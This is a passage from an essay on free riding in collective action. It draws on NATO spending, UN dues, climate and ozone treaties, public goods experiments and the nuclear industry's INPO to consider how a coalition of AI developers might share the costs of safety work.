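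| Member | Defence spending in 2026, percent of GDP | Share of NATO's spending divided by share of its GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 | 1.9 |
| Estonia | 5.11 | 1.8 |
| Latvia | 4.92 | 1.7 |
| Poland | 4.68 | 1.6 |
| Greece | 3.65 | 1.3 |
| United States | about 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Netherlands | 2.58 | 0.9 |
| France | about 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Slovenia | 1.61 | 0.6 |

In 1964, the largest economy in NATO spent the highest share of its GDP on defense, and the smallest spent the lowest. Three of the alliance's smaller economies now spend the highest shares, while the United States has fallen from 3.71 percent in 2014 to about 3.2 percent. Germany, Europe's largest economy, spent 2.39 percent in 2025, which was below the alliance's average. Norway has become the first European ally on record to spend more per head than the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending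 tracker* (2025).

If a member's benefit depends on the size of its economy, the exploitation hypothesis now fails, because Lithuania pays nearly twice its proportionate share and France pays about 30 percent less than its share. But Olson and Zeckhauser define a large member as one that values the good highly, and a Lithuanian government that fears invasion may well benefit more from spending 5.33 percent of GDP on defense than France does from spending 2 percent.

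Lithuania's high defence spending fits the theory if Lithuania values defence highly, but the hypothesis can never fail if that spending is the only evidence of how much Lithuania values defence. Distance from Russia is a better measure of how much a country values defence, because countries don't choose it, and it predicts the high spending of the Baltic states and Poland. But this only shows that threatened countries spend more. To show that other members exploit them, a researcher would have to establish that the threatened countries' share of the cost exceeds their share of the benefit, and nobody has a good way to measure how much safety each member receives.

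Military spending as a share of GDP can overstate an ally's contribution to the common defence. Greece's share is high partly because its forces have long prepared for a possible conflict with Turkey, a fellow member. Greece was also the only ally whose defence spending did not outpace inflation between 2022 and 2025. A ranking of AI developers by safety spending could similarly overstate the contribution of a developer that spent heavily on protecting its own trade secrets.

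The United States still accounts for a larger share of NATO members' defence spending than of their combined GDP, though the gap has narrowed. In 2025 it accounted for 60 percent of the spending and 52 percent of the GDP, according to the trade publication Airforce Technology. ICDS puts the American share of spending at 57 percent in 2026, down from about 70 percent in 2021. These figures include the whole American defence budget, including forces in Asia and the Middle East. If about a fifth of that budget serves purposes outside NATO, and all of the other members' spending serves the alliance, the United States already pays no more than its GDP share of the alliance's defence.

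## International funds and treaties that bind members to pay

Each NATO government sets its own defence budget, but members pay for the alliance's shared facilities in agreed percentages. Because the same countries contribute under both rules at once, comparing their contributions gives some idea of whether the rule affects what they pay.

### NATO's shared budgets

In 1960 the shared facilities were mainly supply depots, pipelines and similar infrastructure. Members paid for them by marginal cost sharing, which Olson and Zeckhauser expected to remove the tendency of large members to overpay.

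The correlation between members' national income and the percentage of it that they spent on infrastructure was −0.538. For the percentage spent on national defence in 1964, the correlation with economic size was 0.49. Smaller members thus tended to spend a larger share of their income on infrastructure than larger members did, and a smaller share on national defence. The table shows this contrast in 1960 for six of the 14 members that Olson and Zeckhauser studied.

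| Member | Percent of members' combined income | Percent of infrastructure costs | Percent of military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.0 | 37.0 | 74.2 |
| Britain | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| West Germany | 7.9 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Norway | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Portugal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

As with the defence budgets, one or two countries strongly affect the correlation. Without the United States, it weakens to −0.42, which could be due to chance. Without Portugal, which paid unusually little towards infrastructure for such a small economy, it strengthens to −0.80.

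It is less clear that cost sharing made the smaller members pay more. Members negotiated the percentages, so the correlation reflects terms they had already agreed to. The smaller members also had other reasons to accept those terms. The facilities were all in continental Europe, they eventually became the property of the host country, and building them brought in foreign currency. Because the programme was cheap, a small country could also gain prestige by offering a generous share. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge all of this. Their theory predicts only that large members will stop overpaying under cost sharing, so explaining why small members paid more than their share requires these private benefits.

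The type of spending may matter as well as the payment rule. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, divided national defence budgets from 1991 to 2022 into four categories. Free riding was greatest for equipment, then operations and maintenance, then personnel, and least for infrastructure. An ally can rely on a neighbour's fighter jets more easily than on its barracks. Since each government paid for its own infrastructure in these figures, cost sharing cannot explain the result. Some of what Olson and Zeckhauser found for 1960 might therefore have appeared under any payment rule.

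A fixed formula also does not stop a powerful member from demanding better terms. SIPRI's *NATO’s direct funding arrangements* (2024) describes how, under American pressure, the allies agreed in 2019 to cut the US share of the common budgets from about 22 percent to 16 percent, the same as Germany's. The European members and Canada then paid 84 percent of these budgets, although ICDS expects them to account for only 42.7 percent of NATO's total defence spending in 2026. They could afford to give way because the common budgets were small, at just under €3.8 billion in 2024, or about 0.3 percent of what members had spent on their own forces the year before.

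The allies have since raised the limit on common funding to €6.5 billion for 2027, according to NATO (2026), and approved a €27 billion plan for fuel storage and pipelines. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts that members will agree to larger budgets when each pays only a percentage of the cost, but the war in Ukraine would have pushed spending up anyway. The rule probably keeps members from leaving others to pay their share of a pipeline. The allies have never applied it to their main forces, where it would cost them far more.

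### Dues at the United Nations

The United Nations also divides its costs by formula, among 193 members with much less in common. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the formula accounts for national income, population and debt. Under it, the United States owes 22 percent of the $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026, China 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent. The UN Charter legally obliges members to pay.

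Larger UN members were more likely to pay their dues in full, even though all members were legally obliged to pay and could lose prestige and rights if they fell behind. Olson and Zeckhauser found a correlation of 0.404 between the size of 97 members' economies and the percentage of their dues that they paid in 1961. Foreign aid, which no formula governs, showed a similar pattern. Among the rich democracies, the correlation between income and the share of it given as aid was 0.77 in 1960, and 0.44 in a different set of figures for 1962. The 1962 result covers only 12 countries and could be due to chance. The link between size and payment may be weaker at the UN because a formula sets the dues, but aid also differs from dues in many other ways.

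Peacekeeping allows a closer comparison, because governments pay for UN missions through compulsory dues and for other missions voluntarily. NATO members, for example, can choose whether to join a NATO operation, and those that join cover their own costs. Khusrav Gaibulloev, Todd Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu compared the two kinds of mission in *Demands for UN and Non-UN Peacekeeping* (2009) and found that contributors' own interests, such as trade, did more to explain spending on the voluntary missions than on the UN ones. Compulsory dues can therefore fund work that serves no particular member, as long as members pay them.

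The pattern of 1961 has since reversed, and the United States, the largest contributor, now owes the most. It paid nothing in 2025, and the UN ended the year with record regular-budget arrears of $1.57 billion. UN officials attributed 95 percent of the arrears to the United States, according to Newsday. In the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), the UN's top management official warned that cash for the regular budget would run out in mid-August.

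Other members did not follow the American example. By the end of April 2026, 106 had paid their regular dues in full, up from 101 a year earlier and the most at that time of year for two decades. But they did not make up the shortfall. In the alliance model, members spend more when the largest one spends less, whereas a government owes the UN the same amount whether or not the others pay. The UN therefore had to cut its work. It reduced peacekeeping spending by 15 percent, and Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reports that the revised budget had 18.8 percent fewer posts than in 2025.

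A UN rule made the shortage worse by requiring the organization to credit unspent money to its members, even if it had never received the money. Global Policy Forum's *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* (2026) gives the example of a $1 billion budget of which the UN collects $800 million and spends $900 million. The UN would owe its members a $100 million refund despite having spent more than it collected. In early 2026 it returned $227 million that it had never collected. The General Assembly has now limited refunds to money the UN receives, for a four-year trial period, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US China* (2026). An AI coalition that promised to refund unspent dues would need the same limit from the start.

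The main penalty for members that don't pay their UN dues is losing their vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, this happens once a member owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. In casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), the policy researcher Eugene Chen estimated that the United States might have to pay about $1 billion in 2026 to keep its vote, and he thought it highly unlikely that it would pay.

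The United States paid almost exactly that amount. It sent $160 million in February, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), and another $827 million in September. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that a UN spokesman then said the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027. The administration was also using its payments to press for UN reform, but the closeness of the two figures suggests the penalty affected how much it paid.

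A member can owe nearly two years' dues indefinitely without losing its vote, provided it pays enough each year to stay below the limit. The United States still owed $4.26 billion at the end of September, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Even if the United States lost its vote in the General Assembly, it would keep its veto in the Security Council. The penalty also has little effect on a country that cannot pay, such as Venezuela, which has lost its vote over a much smaller debt.

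Part of the American debt comes from a disagreement over the formula. The UN charges the United States 26.15 percent of peacekeeping costs, but a law that Congress passed in 1994 limits payment to 25 percent. The difference is about $61 million on the $5.3 billion in peacekeeping dues that the UN had billed by April for the 2025–26 financial year. That is small beside peacekeeping arrears of $2.95 billion, so the debt has grown recently mainly because the United States has chosen to withhold money. The UN bills members separately for most missions, so the United States can also pay for those it likes, such as those in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and withhold money from others.

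The formula settles what most members owe without a new negotiation every year, and most of them pay. They may do so partly because the sums are small and they value their membership. The formula worked for the largest member only as long as its government accepted it. An AI coalition that relied on one company for a fifth of its budget would run the same risk. It could limit the damage by capping each member's share, or by delaying a member's access to new research as soon as it missed a payment.

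### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

The UN can bill governments that have already joined, but a country negotiating a new treaty can stay out and still benefit from what the others do. A self-enforcing agreement is one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, given how the others would respond. Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such an agreement can attract many countries when there is little to gain from cooperation, but may attract only a few when there is a lot to gain.

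Suppose ten identical developers each gain $1 million from every unit of safety work that any of them does. Doing q units costs a developer q²/2 million dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. A developer acting alone does one unit. Members of an agreement choose the amount that is best for the group, which is three units each if three developers join and ten each if all ten do.

| Members | Units per member | Net gain per member, millions of dollars | Net gain per outsider, millions of dollars |
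|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50.0 | – |

If three developers have joined, a fourth earns $15.5 million by staying out and only $14 million by joining, so the agreement stops growing at three members. It achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. All ten developers would be much better off if they all joined, but each could then do better still by leaving.

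A less demanding agreement can hold more members. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett argued that countries may prefer a broad but shallow treaty to a narrow but deep one. Suppose the ten developers agree that each member will do only 35 percent of the amount that is jointly best for the group, whatever its size. With ten members, each does 3.5 units and gains $28.88 million. If one left, the other nine would cut back to 3.15 units each, and the leaver would gain $28.85 million, slightly less than by staying. All ten therefore stay, and they achieve nearly half of the possible improvement. This works only if the other nine would in fact cut back, although they would do better to increase their efforts.

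The 2015 Paris climate agreement is a broad treaty with modest demands. Zeckhauser observes that countries chose the base years that suited them. Russia pledged to keep its emissions at 70 to 75 percent of their 1990 level, when they had already fallen by nearly 30 percent. A country can keep such a pledge by doing almost nothing beyond what it would do anyway, so keeping it is poor evidence that the treaty worked.

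A minimum participation clause is meant to prevent free riding by making an agreement take effect only when enough members have joined. If all ten developers had to sign, each would be choosing between $50 million with the agreement and $9.5 million without it, so each would sign. But if one refused, the other nine could earn $41.5 million each by going ahead without that developer, so they would be tempted to drop the clause. The one that refused would then earn $81.5 million, so a developer that expects the others to drop the clause has good reason to refuse.

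The clause can also give one country a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, could take effect only if it included industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to join in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. An AI agreement that required every leading developer to join would likewise let the last one demand concessions before joining.

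### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the main counterexample to this pessimism. Every UN member has joined, and countries have stopped using nearly all the chemicals it originally covered. The treaty combined a participation clause with trade restrictions and, from 1990, payments to poorer members.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The consumption requirement mattered more, because it protected early members from making expensive changes while most large users stayed out. It was also low enough that no small user could block the treaty.

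Members also agreed to stop importing the chemicals from non-members from 1990, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. The restrictions covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They gave countries a selective incentive to join, because a country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers, and its losses would grow as more countries joined. The threat was believable because carrying it out also protected the members' own industries from competitors that did not follow the rules.

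China and India wanted help with the cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and trade restrictions alone did not satisfy them. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay poorer members' extra costs of complying. The initial budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also had ten more years to meet the original limits.

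The contributors share the fund's costs according to the UN's scale of dues. Over the fund's first three decades, they paid more than 90 percent of what they had pledged, and former communist countries in economic difficulty owed much of the unpaid amount. The UN's regular budget uses nearly the same formula but has recently had a far worse payment record. Contributors had a direct interest in the fund's success, because growing use of the chemicals in China and India could have undone their own reductions.

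The richest members may have needed little persuasion. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. This made it a privileged group, one that stands to gain enough to act by itself. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, found that many countries had reduced their emissions before the treaty required it, and that richer countries had generally cut more. They concluded that the early limits largely formalized cuts that governments were already willing to make.

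The payments and trade restrictions more plausibly changed what poorer countries did. China and India joined soon after the members had agreed to pay, but the trade restrictions were taking effect at about the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. An AI coalition could copy this by paying for safety work at developers that cannot afford it and restricting members' business with those that refuse. The payments would be easier to arrange if the coalition's richest members believed that safety was worth the money even if nobody else contributed, as the United States believed about protecting the ozone layer.

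### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed using trade to solve the free rider problem in climate policy. Members of a club would agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be simple to apply because it would not depend on how much carbon went into a product. It is meant to make staying out cost a country more than joining.

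Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which of them would join at carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. The table summarises the results.

| Carbon price per ton | Participation in the club |
|---|---|
| Any of the four, with no tariff | No stable club |
| $12.50 or $25 | All or nearly all regions, with a tariff of a few percent |
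| $50 | Many regions, but only with a higher tariff |
| $100 | Far from complete, even with a 10 percent tariff |

The first row matches Barrett's result. The other rows suggest that a modest penalty can support a large agreement if the agreement does not require too much of its members. At a high carbon price, a region may prefer paying the tariff to joining, just as a developer might prefer losing some customers to delaying its best model by a year.

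Nordhaus's tariff is more credible than other penalties because, within limits, it benefits the countries that charge it at the expense of those that pay it. A country that stops cutting its own emissions to punish a free rider harms itself and everyone else, so the free rider may doubt that it will do so. Withholding safety methods from a careless AI developer has a similar problem, since it may leave everyone less safe. Closing members' markets to the developer's products would be closer to Nordhaus's tariff.

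The model is built so that the penalty causes the contributions. Its main results leave out retaliation, although large exporters might well respond with tariffs of their own. The participation figures also assume that a club already exists and that its members are willing to impose the tariff. Nordhaus accepted that governments would have to change trade law to allow the scheme. The Climate Club that G7 governments set up in December 2022 has no such tariff, so it does not test his proposal.

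## Laboratory experiments on group contributions

Economists can test the effect of a rule, such as a penalty for free riders, by having groups of people play for real money and changing one rule at a time. These experiments are small in scale, but they allow a comparison that treaties do not, since governments cannot sign the same treaty both with and without a penalty. In one such experiment, the public goods game, each player divides a sum between a private account and a common project that benefits the whole group.

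### The standard game

In the most common version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round, which they later exchange for money. Each token contributed to the common project pays every player 0.4 tokens, regardless of who contributed it. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, and the other three gain 1.2 tokens in total.

If all four players keep everything, each ends the round with 20 tokens. If they all contribute everything, each ends with 32. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs ends with 44, and the contributors end with 24 each. A player always earns the most by keeping every token, but the group earns the least when everyone does this.

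Players who cared only about money would contribute nothing from the start. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which players began by contributing 40 to 60 percent of their tokens on average. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the others gave very little.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to the many people who will contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than they do. Contributions can then fall steeply even if nobody sets out to give nothing. If every player gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will be down to about 1.3 tokens each by the tenth round.

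In the alliance model of free riding, a member spends less when its partners spend more. Many laboratory players do the opposite, contributing more when their partners contribute more and less when they contribute less. If AI developers behave like these players, a company that cuts its safety budget may prompt others to cut theirs rather than spend more to compensate.

### Paying to punish free riders

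Fehr and Gächter let players punish each other after each round. Players saw what the other three had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. One punishment point cost one token and took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round. The price per point rose as players bought more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total. The 112 students played ten rounds with this option and ten without it, some in fixed groups and others in groups that changed every round.

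| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players paid to punish others even in the final round, which a selfish player would never do because there is no future behaviour left to influence. The further a player's contribution fell below the average, the more heavily others punished that player. In fixed groups, players who had kept tokens back raised their contributions in the next round after 89 percent of punishments, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

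In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 percent less than groups that could not. Groups with fixed membership had caught up by the fourth round, while groups with changing membership needed nine rounds. By the end, punishment had raised earnings by about 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in changing ones, because players contributed more and had less reason to punish. A coalition that introduces penalties may therefore be worse off at first, until its members take them seriously.

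The result does not hold everywhere. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and a player could pay one token to deduct three from another member. The table gives the results for seven of the cities.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
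|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions. The main reason seems to be that some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90). Revenge is a likely motive, since players who had been punished in one round tended to punish high contributors more in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but they had most reason to suspect high contributors.

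Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. These correlations come from only 16 groups of students, so they cannot establish why punishment failed in a particular city. They suggest that penalties work better when members already agree on what each should contribute. An AI coalition that punished a company for neglecting safety before its members had agreed on a standard might start a feud.

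Punishment may raise contributions but still leave the group worse off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues tested 360 versions of the public goods game on 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as the number of rounds and whether players could see each other's earnings. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. A coalition that judged its penalties only by members' contributions could miss such a loss.

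### Creating a body with power over its members

Members of a coalition can set up a body to punish free riders instead of doing it themselves. But as with a treaty, each member would prefer to stay outside while the others join. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied this problem with groups of four who played together for 20 rounds.

In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join. The volunteers then learned how many others had volunteered and voted on whether to go ahead. If the vote was unanimously in favor, the members had to contribute all 20 tokens and share a cost of two tokens, while outsiders could contribute as little as they liked.

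With a return of 0.4 per token, three members would earn about 23.3 tokens each if the outsider contributed nothing, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The outsider would earn 44 tokens, but only 31.5 if it joined, so the theory of self-enforcing treaties predicts a body with three members and one free rider.

When three players volunteered, they created the body only 23 percent of the time, giving up a likely gain rather than letting the fourth player benefit for free. When all four volunteered, they created it 69 percent of the time. Of all the bodies created, 83 percent included everyone. Groups with the option to create a body contributed an average of 10.6 tokens per player, compared with 5.0 in groups without it.

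In this experiment, the volunteers usually refused to proceed without the fourth player, which made staying out much less attractive. This is encouraging for minimum participation clauses, which become ineffective if members are expected to drop them. However, these refusals left groups without such a body in 57 percent of rounds, although groups became better at creating one with practice.

The benefits were smaller when contributions were more productive. With a return of 0.65 per token, players who could create a body contributed 14.1 tokens on average and those who could not contributed 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. In rounds when groups could create a body but failed to create one, they contributed only 8.5 tokens. Failed negotiations may discourage voluntary contributions, though the evidence is weak.

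The result was less hopeful in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, where few players joined a coalition that required members to do whatever was best for them jointly, much as the theory predicts. Kosfeld and colleagues also made enforcement automatic, so nobody could join and then break the rules. An AI coalition would have to inspect its members as well as persuade them to join.

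### Weakest-link games and group size

Groups can fail for reasons other than free riding. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) analyses a 1990 experiment in which the group's success depended on the member who made the least effort. Players chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every level of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every level of their own.

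Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number than the rest, so players had no reason to free ride. But a player who chose 7 when another chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

In groups of 14 to 16, 72 percent of players fell to the lowest contribution level within ten rounds. In pairs that stayed together, 90 percent reached the highest level within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, there was no clear trend.

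A simple calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a player thinks each of the others has a 95 percent chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 then has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all the others choose 7. That chance is 95 percent with one partner and 86 percent with three. With 14 partners it is only 49 percent, so the player should choose 1 despite being confident in each of the others. On this reasoning, a few leading AI developers could coordinate on strict security for their models much more easily than an alliance of 15 companies.

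The experimenters also made effort free for the large groups. Within five rounds, 96 percent of players chose the highest level. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent dropped to the lowest level within another five rounds. Subsidising safety work at every developer might therefore produce a high common standard, but that standard might not last after the subsidy ended.

### Catastrophes with a known or unknown threshold

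The danger of a catastrophe can make people contribute if they know how much is enough to prevent it. Suppose four players with 20 tokens each must contribute 40 in total to avoid a disaster that would take 15 from each of them. If the other three give 10 each, the fourth does better to give the remaining 10 than to free ride and lose 15 in the disaster.

Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60 tokens. Each token given within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points. This reduction is worth about 0.38 tokens to the player who gives the token and 1.5 to the group, so, as in the standard game, each player does best to keep the token.

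In this example, players have a reason to contribute only when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 tokens. If the range runs from 35 to 45, contributing another token is worth 1.5 tokens to the player who gives it. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster matters less, because if each player is equally likely to lose 10 or 20 tokens, the average loss is still 15.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction that groups succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is below a dividing line and fail when it is above. The results strongly supported the prediction, with behaviour changing sharply around the line.

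This is a problem for AI safety because nobody knows how much work would prevent a catastrophe. Better science might narrow the range, but narrowing it modestly could leave behaviour unchanged. In the example, halving the range from 40 to 20 tokens would raise the value of a token to its owner only to 0.75, which is still less than it costs.

### Players with unequal resources

Fehr and Gächter, Herrmann and colleagues, and Kosfeld and colleagues all gave their players equal endowments, so their experiments do not test whether small members exploit large ones. Unequal endowments alone would not make the standard game such a test. A player with 40 tokens would still lose 0.6 on each token contributed, so in theory neither rich nor poor players would contribute anything. The test also needs a project whose returns diminish, as they do in the alliance model.

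Inequality also makes it harder to agree on a fair rule, as with Zeckhauser's farmers. If players with 40, 20, 10 and 10 tokens must raise 40 together, equal payments of 10 would take everything from the two poorest. Equal percentages would take half of each player's tokens, so the richest would pay 20. Kosfeld's players gave up money to avoid an arrangement in which one of them paid nothing, so a dispute over which rule is fair could easily prevent an agreement that would benefit everyone.

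### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies in a race much like the one language models played in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Unsafe development again moved a company 1.5 steps per round instead of one, and it also earned the company more in the short term. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the company ahead at the end won a prize. A winner that had developed unsafely could lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version, if the company had chosen unsafe development every round, and lower if it had done so only in some rounds.

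Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference among the 338 people they analysed. A separate test of players' willingness to take risks also did not predict who would choose unsafe development.

A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. When the companies were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both companies had chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Both findings come from exploratory analysis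 done after the predictions failed, so they need to be tested on new data.

Like the race between language models, this experiment tests corner-cutting, because each company risked only its own earnings. Players still matched each other's behaviour, much as they do in public goods games. Both kinds of experiment suggest that if one leading developer is visibly careless, the others could become careless too.

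Companies may also start leaving some of these decisions to AI systems. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models played a public goods game and chose in each round whether to join a group that could impose sanctions. Models designed to reason before answering became free riders. Newer models may behave differently, but a coalition should not assume that AI negotiators will be as willing as humans to make sacrifices to cooperate.

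### From students to companies and states

Frontier AI developers resemble the more successful laboratory groups in some ways. They are few, they deal with each other for years, and they can remember how the others behaved. When players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could punish each other, keeping the same people in each group instead of changing them raised average contributions from 11.5 to 17.0 tokens.

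Players in those experiments saw exactly what everyone had contributed, but developers see only press releases, published research and occasional audits. A coalition with poor information will sometimes punish a careful member by mistake, which weakens the incentive to contribute much as antisocial punishment does. Coalitions may therefore need better accounts of what members spend on safety before they introduce penalties.

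Rivalry makes the problem of punishing high contributors worse. Students who punished them usually paid to do so and gained only satisfaction. An AI company would also have a commercial motive to accuse a careful competitor unfairly, because it could win customers by having that competitor suspended from a joint programme. Having an independent body decide penalties, instead of the members, would remove some of this temptation.

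The decision-makers in these experiments also differ from company boards and governments. Fehr and Gächter attribute punishment largely to anger, and people who imagined meeting a free rider after contributing generously reported strong anger. A board or government has to justify its spending on punishing others to shareholders or voters, who may not feel that anger.

Finally, students in that experiment earned an average of $34 for about two hours, so their willingness to give up a few tokens to punish a free rider is poor evidence that a developer would give up months of revenue, or that a state would risk a trade war, to do the same. Larger stakes could also increase contributions, since a company that feared a real catastrophe would have far more reason to contribute than a student who feared losing 15 tokens. The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing which rules to try than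 for predicting how much safety spending those rules would produce.

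## Industry safety bodies before AI

Competing companies have sometimes set up a body to police one another's safety, usually after an accident at one of them turned the public against them all. An industry's reputation is a public good among its members. For example, every nuclear utility gains when people trust nuclear power, whether or not it helped earn that trust. Nash, who has compared such bodies, notes that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considered unsafe or unable to control themselves.

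### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. The utilities shared a reputation, and they also had a financial reason to watch one another. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner may have to pay more than $150 million towards the damage from an accident at another owner's reactor. Devanney, a blogger critical of government nuclear regulation, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were in effect each other's insurers.

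INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Most of it comes from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from utilities and similar organisations, typically for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected the industry to send another 650 people on short assignments in 2025. These loans are a joint product, since the employees help to inspect other companies' plants and take what they learn back to their own employers.

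A full evaluation takes a team of roughly 18 to 25 experts, many of them from other utilities. They watch maintenance and training and test the control room crew in a simulated emergency. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. A smaller team visits about two years later, and then the cycle starts again. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

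The plant receives a score from 1, the best, to 5, and the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. INPO keeps the details confidential because it thinks employees would be less frank if outsiders could read the reports. The public therefore learns very little from these inspections, which are among the most thorough in American industry.

Members must also report equipment failures and other incidents, within six working days in the most urgent cases. INPO analyses the reports and sends the lessons to all its members. This exchange of incident information is the club good described earlier, but INPO also requires members to act on the most important lessons, and its inspectors later check whether they did.

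### Pressure from peers, insurers and the regulator

The chief executives of the member companies govern INPO, and according to a presentation published by CSIS, all of them attend their annual conference. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a 1994 book about INPO, described how its president compared plants' ratings in front of the executives at these meetings. A chief executive whose plant scored badly had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could ruin them too.

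If embarrassment fails, INPO can take its complaint to the utility's board. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. Early the next year, INPO told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and the company's president and chairman soon left. INPO can also suspend a member, although it has generally relied on peer pressure among executives.

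INPO's ratings affect what its members pay for insurance. Most utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together, and they have authorised INPO to give the insurer its evaluation reports. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The premiums are a selective incentive, and the reports give the insurer information about the plant that customers and journalists don't have.

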